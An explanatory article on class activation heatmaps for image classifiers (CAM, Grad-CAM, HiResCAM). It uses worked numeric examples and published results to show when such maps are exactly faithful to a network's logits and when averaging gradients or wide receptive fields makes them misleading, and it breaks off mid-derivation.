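# Class-activation and logit-based heatmaps for image classifiers: how they work and how far they can be trusted

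## What a classifier computes and what a heatmap claims about it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as "train", "boat" or "horse". A class activation heatmap spreads the score for one class over the picture, usually as a see-through layer of colour, to show which regions raised it. Engineers use these maps to check whether a network relies on sensible evidence, and to locate objects that nobody has outlined by hand.

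The earliest method in this family, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), ranked single pixels by how strongly a small change in each would move the class score. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map (CAM), which works on a coarse grid of features near the end of the network. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, preprint 2016, conference paper 2017) extended CAM to many more kinds of network. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) lists these methods among the most widely used visual explanations, and *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to classifiers that read mammograms.

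### From pixels to a score

The basic operation in these networks is convolution. A filter is a small block of learned numbers, say 3 by 3 for each of the red, green and blue values in a photograph. The network lays the filter over one spot, multiplies each of its 27 numbers by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter and repeats the calculation. A filter with negative numbers on its left side and positive ones on its right gives a large result wherever a dark area meets a lighter one to its right. Most networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter produces a grid of values called a feature map, or channel, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 of them. Later layers run the same operation on the previous layer's feature maps, so their filters can respond to combinations of edges, and eventually to things like wheels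 or fur.

The grid shrinks along the way because some layers move their filters two positions at a time or keep a single value from each small neighbourhood. ResNet-50, a standard network in heatmap experiments, halves the grid's width and height five times, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels at each. Each of these 49 positions, or cells, lines up with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

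That limits how fine a map can be. Zhou and colleagues blamed the 7 by 7 grid of GoogLeNet, another common network, for imprecise localisation, and removed several layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, which is still coarse. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports maps from a grid of this size, where each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels. They pick out the region that matters but cannot resolve the edges of single fingers. The values in a cell also depend on far more than the patch underneath it, because every layer draws on a neighbourhood of the layer below. In ResNet-50 they can depend on practically the whole image. A bright cell therefore marks where a feature value sits in the grid, but some of the pixels that affect that value may lie outside the patch under the cell.

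Two short steps lead from the last grid to the scores. Global average pooling replaces each feature map by its mean over all cells. The linear head, which is the final layer, then computes a weighted sum of these means for each class and adds a constant, the bias. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. The pooled feature $F^k$ and the score $y^c$ of class $c$ are

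$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k F^k,$$

where $w^c_k$ is the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$ and $b^c$ is the bias. This raw score is the logit.

Suppose one channel responds to rails, with a value of 9.8 in five of the 49 cells and zero in the rest. Its mean is 1. If its weight for "train" is 2, the rails add 2 to the train logit, and if its weight for "boat" is −1, they take 1 off the boat logit. Now move those five values to any other cells. The mean stays the same, and so does every logit. The head receives no positions at all, which is why a heatmap has to go back to the grid as it stood before the averaging. (Some older networks, VGG-16 for instance, have several fully connected layers where ResNet-50 has its pooling and single linear layer, and for them the arithmetic is less tidy.)

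A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_d e^{y^d}}.$$

With logits of 5 for "train", 3 for "tram" and 0 for "boat", softmax gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. When a picture can have several labels, classifiers usually use the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-y^c})$, which converts each logit separately. *Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier of this kind. Most heatmap methods start from the logit, because the softmax probability for "train" also rises when the logit for "tram" falls. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using logits when they generated pictures that a network would score highly for a given class.

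Many methods also need the gradient of a logit, which is how fast the logit would change if one pixel or feature value changed slightly while everything else at that level stayed fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every pixel and feature value. Simonyan and colleagues explain the use of gradients with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a weight is a fair measure of a pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a weighted sum approximates it near any given image, and the gradients are the weights of that sum. The approximation can fail for larger changes. A gradient is also different from a contribution. In a weighted sum, a feature with weight 2 and value 0 has a gradient of 2 but adds nothing to the score.

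### From the score to a picture

To make a heatmap, the user first picks a class, often the one with the highest score, and a layer, often the last convolutional one. The method assigns each feature map in that layer a weight for the chosen class, multiplies the maps by their weights and adds them up cell by cell. Eshghi and colleagues write the common form as

$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big),$$

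where $\alpha^c_k$ is the weight of channel $k$ and $h$ is usually ReLU. Much of the variety in the family lies in $\alpha^c_k$. CAM takes it from the linear head and Grad-CAM computes it from gradients.

For a 7 by 7 layer, the sum is a grid of 49 numbers, some possibly negative. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which removes any region that counted against the class. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, producing 50,176 values from the original 49. The soft, rounded blobs in these heatmaps come largely from this interpolation.

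Finally, software usually rescales each map so that its largest value becomes 1, and colours that value red. Full red can therefore mean a large contribution in one image and a tiny one in another. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that the choice of rescaling can determine whether a gradient map seems to put strong weight on a region, and they warn against trusting such maps fully. The palette has no fixed meaning either. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for the class in some panels and blue marks it in others.

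### Trains and tracks

A person who sees a red patch over a locomotive may conclude that the network used this region to arrive at "train", and also that the train is in this region. Often both are true, so it is easy to confuse the two conclusions.

A classifier can recognize an object by its surroundings, and the standard example is trains on tracks. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) describe the cause in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*. In training, the network gets a label for the whole image but not the object's location. If nearly every photograph of a train also shows rails, and few other photographs do, a channel that responds to rails can reduce the training error about as well as one that responds to locomotives, because the labels don't distinguish between the two.

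At least one successful classifier seems to have relied mainly on context. Fraunhofer HHI (2019), a German research institute, reported that the system, which had won several international competitions, used rails to identify trains and a lot of water to identify ships. Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) shows a heatmap from the same research, in which the pixels that determine whether an image is classified as "train" belong to the rails. The researchers made it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which is outside the CAM family and passes the score back through the model to the pixels.

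Faithfulness is how well a heatmap reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person thinks the model should use. If a classifier recognizes trains by the rails, a heatmap for "train" that highlights the rails is faithful, even though it is useless for finding the train. A heatmap that neatly covers the locomotive is more plausible, and most people would prefer it, but it is wrong about the classifier.

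What it means for a classifier to have "used" a region depends on how faithfulness is defined. Selvaraju and colleagues define it broadly, as the ability to explain accurately the function that the model has learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, is stricter and requires a map to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues ask whether the regions that a map ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention. Their version is the easiest to work with because the tester must state what happens to the region. Blacking out the rails, for example, may give a different answer from painting gravel over them.

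*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the rail heatmap, reports such an intervention on photographs of horses. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, and recognised horses very well. For some of the photographs, its heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network fine-tuned on the same dataset. These edits showed that the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was faithful, which its appearance alone could not have shown, because an incorrect heatmap could also highlight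 the tag.

Plausible maps are still useful. In weakly supervised segmentation, researchers turn heatmaps into object outlines so they don't have to draw them by hand, and any rail inside the outline of a train is a mistake. Lee and colleagues counted such mistakes on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. For every 100 pixels that CAM correctly assigned to a train, it wrongly assigned 11 pixels of railroad. For boats, it wrongly assigned 74 pixels of water. These errors make the outlines worse, but they don't show whether the maps are faithful, because if the classifier did rely on the water, a map that left it out would be less faithful.

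Kolesnikov and Lampert grouped the features from the regions that CAM had marked into a few clusters per class, and a person labelled each cluster as object or distractor. In 182 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at least one cluster was a distractor. Deleting the distractor regions from the maps raised localisation accuracy from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles. They did not retrain the classifier, so any contribution from snow to the "snowmobile" score remained, but the improved map no longer showed it.

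The founding papers tend to conflate what the model used with where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues rank pixels by their influence on the score and expect the top ones to lie on the object. Zhou and colleagues describe their maps as the regions "used by the CNN" to identify a category, yet grade them by how well they yield boxes around objects. Selvaraju and colleagues expect a good explanation to localise the category, although they check faithfulness separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects to this conflation because a map can match the human-drawn outline perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

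In medicine the confusion could do harm. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI slices. It was right about 94% of the time, but the brightest point of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 27% of cases. For pituitary tumours the figure was 7%, with accuracy close to 95%. The network may rely on something other than the tumour, since earlier researchers had shown that other information in this dataset, such as the choice of slice, gives the tumour type away. Or the network may use the tumour and the map may be wrong. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline can't show which explanation is right. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* tests mammogram classifiers more directly, without a heatmap. It fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and checks whether the classifier's score drops further than it does when regions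 elsewhere in the breast are filled in the same way.

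## The exact case: splitting a logit over the image

The last two steps of a network like ResNet-50 are an average and a weighted sum, so nobody has to estimate how much each cell contributed to a logit. A little algebra gives the exact figure. Putting the formula for the pooled features into the formula for the logit gives

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) = b^c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

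The inner sum on the right involves a single cell. It is the value of the class activation map in that cell:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The network averages each channel over the image and then weights the averages, whereas CAM weights the channels inside each cell and then averages over the cells. Both orders give the same logit because the calculation contains only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The equality holds for the signed map, before any software sets negative values to zero.

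In their 2016 CAM paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling step as a sum, so the map adds up to the logit. Most networks compute a mean instead, and Draelos and Carin wrote it that way in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). The two versions differ by the constant factor $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. This factor disappears when software rescales the map for display, so it matters only when reading the map in units of the logit. With a mean over 49 cells, a cell with a CAM value of 9.8 adds 0.2 to the logit.

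The bias $b^c$ belongs to no cell, and researchers deal with it in different ways. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had hardly any effect on their networks' accuracy. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, keep it in the prediction but leave it out of the displayed regions, on the grounds that a constant for the whole class is not visual evidence. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, adds it to every cell. That amounts to applying the linear head to one cell as if it were the whole image, and the result is the local logit:

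$$\ell^c_{ij} = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \ell^c_{ij}.$$

The logit is exactly the mean of the local logits.

Adding the bias shifts every cell of a class's map by the same amount, so their order stays the same, but it can change which cells are negative. It can also change which class scores highest in a given cell, since each class has its own bias. In a cell where every feature is zero, the class with the largest bias scores highest, whatever the picture shows there.

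### A grid with four cells

A very small network makes the arithmetic easy to check. Its last grid has four cells and two channels, and its head has no bias. The dog weights are 1 for the first channel and −1 for the second, and the cat weights are −1 and 2.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
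| Dog map | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cat map | −4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The network uses only the two channel means. It computes 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25 for "dog" and −1.5 + 2 × 1.25 = 1 for "cat", so it classifies the picture as a cat. The means of the two maps give the same logits.

The amount of positive evidence in the dog logit depends on the unit used to count it. If we count by cell, cell 1 contributes 4/4 = 1 and cells 2 and 3 together contribute −3/4, so the logit is 1 − 0.75. But cell 2's value of −1 is the sum of 2 from channel 1 and −3 from channel 2. If we count each channel in each cell separately, the positive terms total 6/4 and the negative ones −5/4, so the logit is 1.5 − 1.25. If we merge cells 1 and 2 into one region and cells 3 and 4 into another, the logit is 0.75 − 0.5. The result is 0.25 every time, but a statement like "the positive evidence for dog is 1" is meaningless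 unless it specifies the unit.

The finer count can be useful because it preserves the positive and negative channel contributions that cancel within a cell. A cell with 2 − 3 and a cell with 200 − 201 both appear as −1 on the map, but if the positive contribution grows by 1%, the first cell barely changes and the second rises to +1. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses the finer count to bound how far a CAM value can move under small pixel changes. To find a cell's lowest possible value, it combines the lowest values that channels with positive weights can reach with the highest values that channels with negative weights can reach.

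### Which networks have this form

Zhou and colleagues had to modify their networks to use the identity. They replaced the fully connected layers in AlexNet and VGG, two widely used classifiers of the time, with average pooling and one linear layer. They made a similar change to GoogLeNet, then fine-tuned all three on the 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy, the usual measure on this dataset, counts a prediction as right if the correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes. It fell by about one percentage point for VGG, about two for GoogLeNet and nearly seven for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet recovered most of its loss.

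The resulting maps differed sensibly by class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was brightest over the round upper part and the map for "palace" over the flat lower part. To turn a map into a box, Zhou and colleagues kept the area above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around its largest connected piece. With five guesses per image, their best network had no guess with both the right class and a good enough box for 43% of the validation images, compared with 51% for boxes from pixel gradients on GoogLeNet. These results concern the maps' plausibility. The evidence that CAM is faithful, at least at the level of cells, is the algebra, which doesn't depend on how accurate the boxes are.

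Many later networks already have the required form and need no rebuilding. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. For networks that end in several fully connected layers, they know of no gradient-based method that is guaranteed to highlight only locations the model used.

*Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) also builds the maps into the network, replacing the linear layer with a convolution whose filters cover one cell each. The network computes the class maps first, then averages them to get its prediction. On retinal photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, the modified ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about as accurate as the originals. Among the versions without a penalty on the maps, the largest drop was from 95.3% to 94.2%, for ResNet-50 on the X-rays. By the identity above, ResNet-50's ordinary head and the new one compute the same function when they have the same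 weights. The built-in maps therefore differ less from CAM in this case than the paper implies by treating CAM as an after-the-fact approximation. The practical advantage of building in the maps is that training can penalise large values in them, which makes them sparser.

A head with a ReLU between two layers does not satisfy the identity. Suppose a head adds the two pooled features of the four-cell network, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. It returns 1.5 + 1.25 − 2 = 0.75. Applied to each cell separately, the same head returns 2, 3, 0 and 0. Their mean is 1.25 rather than 0.75 because ReLU replaces the last cell's −2 with 0.

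Karjauv tested how much this matters by training two versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, one with a linear head and one with a three-layer head. Their accuracy on ImageNet was nearly the same, at 70.5% and 71.4%. The correct class had the highest local logit in 53% of the cells on the object with the linear head, but in 16% with the three-layer head. This may be because the larger head relies on combining features from different places, which is possible only after pooling.

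### A label for every cell

CAM compares cells for a fixed class, but the same numbers can also be used to compare classes within a cell. In the four-cell example, "dog" has the higher logit in cell 1 (4 against −4), "cat" has the higher logit in cells 2 and 3, and the two tie in cell 4. The image-level answer, "cat", doesn't show that cell 1 strongly favours "dog". Karjauv calls the grid of local logits for all classes the dense readout, and used it to examine five ready-made ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks. Swin-B is a transformer, a type of network whose layers pass information between distant positions, and MaxViT-B combines both designs. All five end in a 7 by 7 grid.

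ImageNet's validation images come with boxes around the labelled objects. Cells that overlapped any part of a box counted as object cells, and the rest counted as background cells. Karjauv ran each image through the networks three times: unchanged, with everything outside the boxes covered, and with everything inside them covered. The table gives the main results in percent.

| Model | Image classified correctly | Correct label in at least one object cell | Object cells with the correct label | Correct label in at least one background cell | The same, with the object covered |
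|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 93.7 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 94.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 94.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 94.2 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 84.7 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of the images correctly, but the correct label won at least one object cell in 94.3%. So in at least 14% of the images, some cell on the object had the right label while the image got a wrong one. Averaging can cause this, because a strong response in a few cells can be outweighed by the other forty-odd cells. A label can also win the average without winning any cell. If "dog" scores 5 and 0 in two cells, "cat" scores 0 and 5, and "fox" scores 4 in both, then "fox" has the highest average, at 4 compared with 2.5 for each of the others.

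For one or two of the models, the cells' logits may not average exactly to the image's logit. The release notes of the software library that supplied the classifiers, PyPI's *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models*, list a component named "NormMlpClassifierHead" that ConvNeXt and MaxViT share. The name suggests that the head includes a normalisation step. If this step comes after the pooling, it rescales the pooled features according to their own spread, and applying it to each cell separately gives a different result from applying it once to the average. The labels in the cells may still be informative.

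### What guessing would achieve

"At least one cell" is a generous criterion, as each image gets up to 49 attempts. Karjauv gives no chance level, but a rough one is easy to work out. If every cell received a random label from $K$ equally likely classes, independently of the others, the correct label would turn up somewhere in the grid with probability

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^{49}.$$

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes this is about 5%, so luck cannot explain a rate of 94%. Real cells' labels are not independent random guesses. Neighbouring cells share features and often have the same label, so there are fewer separate attempts. But the labels are mostly plausible, so a wrong one is closer to the correct label than a random one would be.

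Top-5 accuracy is a more demanding comparison, because it also allows several attempts but uses only the averaged logits. It was between 94.3% and 96.9% for the five models, slightly above the object-cell rate for each. So on ordinary photographs, averaging does not lose the evidence in the cells, and the grid adds the location of that evidence. When the correct class does not come first, it usually ranks just below the winner.

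The results differ on ImageNet-A, a set of unedited photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of them correctly, but the correct label was the top prediction in at least one cell in 38.9%. For EfficientNet the figures were 3.8% and 30.6%, and for MaxViT 23.3% and 56.9%. Karjauv concludes that many of these failures come from the averaging, and that part of the grid still contains evidence for the right class. That is probably true of some images, since the cells also beat top-5 accuracy here (38.9% against 24.8% for ResNet-50). But the chance level could be much higher than before, because ImageNet-A covers only 200 classes. If predictions are restricted to those, randomly labelled cells would include the correct class in about 22% of the images, which would make EfficientNet's 30.6% much less impressive. The dataset also has no bounding boxes, so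 a correct label counts even if it appears in a patch of sky.

The criterion becomes almost useless with fewer classes and finer grids. Karjauv also trained linear heads on ten existing image encoders using MS-COCO, a photograph dataset with 80 object classes. Several of the encoders have 196 cells, and giving every cell a random label would include any given class 92% of the time. For those encoders, the correct label appeared in at least one background cell in 82% to 91% of the images. The chance level for the background is somewhat lower than 92% because some of the cells lie on the object, but these rates are still weak evidence either way.

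The share of object cells with the correct label is a better measure, because having more cells doesn't make a high score easier. On ImageNet, the models scored between 34% and 77%, while chance is about 0.1%. The clearest result comes from an experiment with artificial images. Karjauv generated pictures with three to five geometric symbols from a set of 20, and labelled each picture with one of its symbols, chosen at random. Because the choice is random, the best possible accuracy is about 26%, and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch came close to that. Yet in 94% of the cells on a symbol, the highest local logit belonged to a symbol present in that cell, compared with around 5% for guessing. The network had learned to recognise symbols where they appeared, although its training labels contained no positions.

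### The right label in the wrong place

With the object in view, Swin and MaxViT assigned the correct class to at least one background cell in about 90% of the images. When Karjauv covered the object, the rate fell to between 36% and 38%. So in more than half of the images, the correct label in the background depended on the object being visible. The transformer layers had probably carried information from the object to the background before the last grid. A heatmap for "warthog" could therefore be bright over a patch of grass that really did contribute to the logit, even though the evidence came from the animal.

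A network that still gives background cells the object's label when the object is covered may be recognising the surroundings. For "basketball", Swin gave the label to at least one background cell in 96% of the images with the ball covered, often where there were players or a court. When Karjauv covered the background instead, the share of object cells with the correct label barely changed (from 33.7% to 33.5% for ResNet-50), so on average the surroundings were not necessary for recognising the object.

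But covering part of a picture has side effects. In ResNet-50, hiding the object made the correct label more common in the background for some classes. For the jacamar, a tropical bird, the rate rose from 33% to 72%. Karjauv examined this effect in a photograph of a garden spider in its web. In the original, the cells over the web had the label "spider web". Covering the spider switched some of them to "garden spider". When a generative model painted the spider out instead, the same cells kept "spider web", but they switched when the mask was laid over this spiderless picture. Changing the mask's colour made no difference. At least in this image, the switch seems to have come from the mask rather than from the network inferring the spider from the web. Masking may therefore also explain part of the 25% to 38% in the last column of the table.

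The classifiers have no "background" class either, so a cell of empty sky must receive one of the 1,000 labels. Ignoring cells with weak scores helps only a little. One such filter lowered ConvNeXt's background rate from 55% to 45% but also reduced the share of correctly labelled object cells from 58% to 54%.

### Exact over cells, not over pixels

In a convolutional network, the region of the image that can affect a feature is called its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width in pixels as

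$$r = 1 + \sum_{l}(k_l - 1)\prod_{m<l} s_m,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_m$ is the number of positions by which the filters in layer $m$ move at each step. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters that move one position at a time give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer moves two positions at a time, the later layers count double and the width is 11. For ResNet-50 the formula gives 483 pixels, enough for even a corner cell to reach across a 224-pixel photograph.

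Most of those pixels have little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by the gradient of a feature with respect to each pixel. Pixels near the centre have more influence mainly because they can reach the feature by more routes. In a row of pixels under two layers of filters three wide, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. With more layers, the numbers approach a bell curve. In a simple stack of $n$ such layers, its width grows with $\sqrt{n}$ while the full receptive field grows with $n$, so the influential part becomes a smaller fraction of the whole as layers are added.

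It is still large compared with a cell. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports measurements for ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, on photographs enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Half of the total influence on the centre of the last grid came from 3.2% of the image, and 99% came from 22%. The 3.2% is equivalent to a square about 183 pixels wide, or nearly six cells at 32 pixels per cell. For the same two shares of influence, *FFNet* (2024) gives 7.9% and 64.6% of the image for ConvNeXt-B, one of the networks with a dense readout in the table above. A 183-pixel square would cover two thirds of an ordinary 224-pixel input, though the spread may be different at that scale.

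This limits what a user can conclude from an exact map. In the four-cell example, setting the features of cell 1 to zero lowers the dog logit from 0.25 to −0.75, a drop of exactly 4/4, as the map predicts. Blacking out the pixels under cell 1 instead changes its features to values that need not be zero, and it can change the other three cells as well, so the map does not predict the effect on the logit. CAM is exactly faithful about how the classifier used the features in the last grid, but the identity guarantees nothing about which pixels it used, even when the map is enlarged to the size of the photograph.

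The gap is smaller in a network with small receptive fields. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 to create BagNet, in which each feature in the last grid depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 in Karjauv's experiments, trained with a later recipe, reached 95.1%. In BagNet, blacking out a patch can affect only the cells whose 33-pixel squares overlap it, and a cell's contribution to the logit comes from the small piece of the photograph around it.

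## Grad-CAM and the error made by averaging gradients

CAM needs a network with average pooling followed by one linear layer. In the original VGG-16, the last grid feeds three fully connected layers with ReLUs in between, so no single weight links a channel to a class. Grad-CAM uses gradients to compute a substitute for that weight.

The user picks a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one. The network processes the image, and a backward pass from the logit gives a gradient for every channel in every cell. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, which makes about 100,000 gradients. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all $Z$ cells:

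$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

This leaves 512 weights, one per channel. Grad-CAM then combines the feature maps as CAM does and applies ReLU:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only regions that support the class, and they expected negative values to belong mostly to other objects.

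Grad-CAM works without rebuilding or retraining the network, and it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The backward pass can start from any differentiable output, so Selvaraju and colleagues also used it on networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. On ImageNet, they turned the maps from an unmodified VGG-16 into bounding boxes. With one guess per image, the class or the box was wrong for 56.5% of the validation images, compared with 57.2% for CAM on a rebuilt VGG. The rebuilt network also misclassified three percentage points more of the images. With five guesses, CAM had a slightly lower error rate, 45.1% compared with 46.4% for Grad-CAM.

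The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and recording how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM map was 0.254, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CAM reached 0.208, and guided backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method, reached 0.168. The paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. But 0.254 is a weak correlation, so the map is a poor guide to which patches change the score most when covered.

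Even a heatmap that isn't very reliable can help researchers spot a possible problem. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team then found that 78% of the doctors in the training set were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the class sizes the same, a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The counts and the retraining confirmed the bias in the data, and neither depended on the maps being accurate in detail.

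### Where the average loses nothing

Suppose average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen grid. Each value of channel $k$ then enters the logit multiplied by $w^c_k/Z$, whichever cell it is in. That number is its gradient, so all $Z$ gradients of a channel are equal and their average is the same number again:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} M^c_{ij}.$$

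Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by the number of cells. In the four-cell network of the previous section, the gradients for "dog" are 1/4 for the first channel and −1/4 for the second, in every cell. The map's values are 1, −0.25, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the dog logit of 0.25. Draelos and Carin point out that a bias in the head drops out of the map, because a constant has no effect on any gradient. So for ResNet-50 or DenseNet, it makes no difference at the last grid whether the software computes CAM or Grad-CAM.

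The gradients of a channel are equal across cells whenever average pooling comes directly after the grid, even if several layers follow the pooling. Averaging them is harmless there too, but the map no longer has to add up to the score. The earlier head that adds the two pooled features of the four-cell network, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU gives a score of 0.75. Every gradient is 1/4, so the map is 1, 1.25, 0.5 and 0, which adds up to 2.75. The difference is the 2 subtracted inside the ReLU. Unlike an ordinary bias, this constant has an effect that depends on the image. If the two pooled features added up to less than 2, the score and all the gradients would be zero and the map would be blank.

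Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, convert malicious programs into images and classify them with MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. They compare Grad-CAM heatmaps with those of HiResCAM, which does not average the gradients. Their network applies average pooling to its final feature maps, followed by two fully connected layers. As a result, on the grid that feeds the pooling, the two methods' heatmaps are identical for every image, so comparing them there cannot show that either is better.

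### One weight for a whole channel

VGG-16 has no global average pooling. Each cell of its final feature map has its own connections to the first fully connected layer, so the same feature can count for a class in one part of the picture and against it in another.

A hypothetical network has a two-by-two grid of cells, one channel that responds to blue, and a linear layer that reads each cell separately. For "boat", blue in the bottom half has a weight of 3 because it is probably water, and blue in the top half has a weight of −1. The photograph shows a deep blue sky over paler water.

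| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the boat logit | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM before ReLU | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times value | −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

There is no bias term, so the logit is the sum of the last row, which is 2. The average gradient is (−1 − 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies all four feature values by 1. Its map is brightest over the sky, which lowered the boat logit, and half as bright over the water, which raised it.

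Draelos and Carin describe the general problem, which is that Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's feature map by a single constant. A positive constant preserves the map's pattern and a negative one reverses its signs everywhere, so Grad-CAM cannot represent a weight that changes size or sign from cell to cell. With hundreds of channels, the resulting errors may cancel or add up, and the finished heatmap does not show which happened.

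Tests with boxes can easily miss this. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the average of each channel's gradients with their maximum, the localisation error on ImageNet rose only from 59.7% to 60.0%. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients, which discards their signs, lowered the error to 58.2%, although the maps looked slightly worse. These errors are higher than the earlier figures because the tests used a single crop of each image. Most ImageNet photographs show one class of object, so a map can produce a good box even when its channel weights are wrong.

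### Multiplying before adding

Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM as a remedy. It uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM but multiplies each one by the feature value in its own cell, and only then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

In the boat example this gives the last row of the table, with the sky negative and the water positive.

The proof that this is exact covers networks in which one linear layer reads the last grid. Such a layer has a separate weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ for every channel in every cell, and the logit is

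$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}.$$

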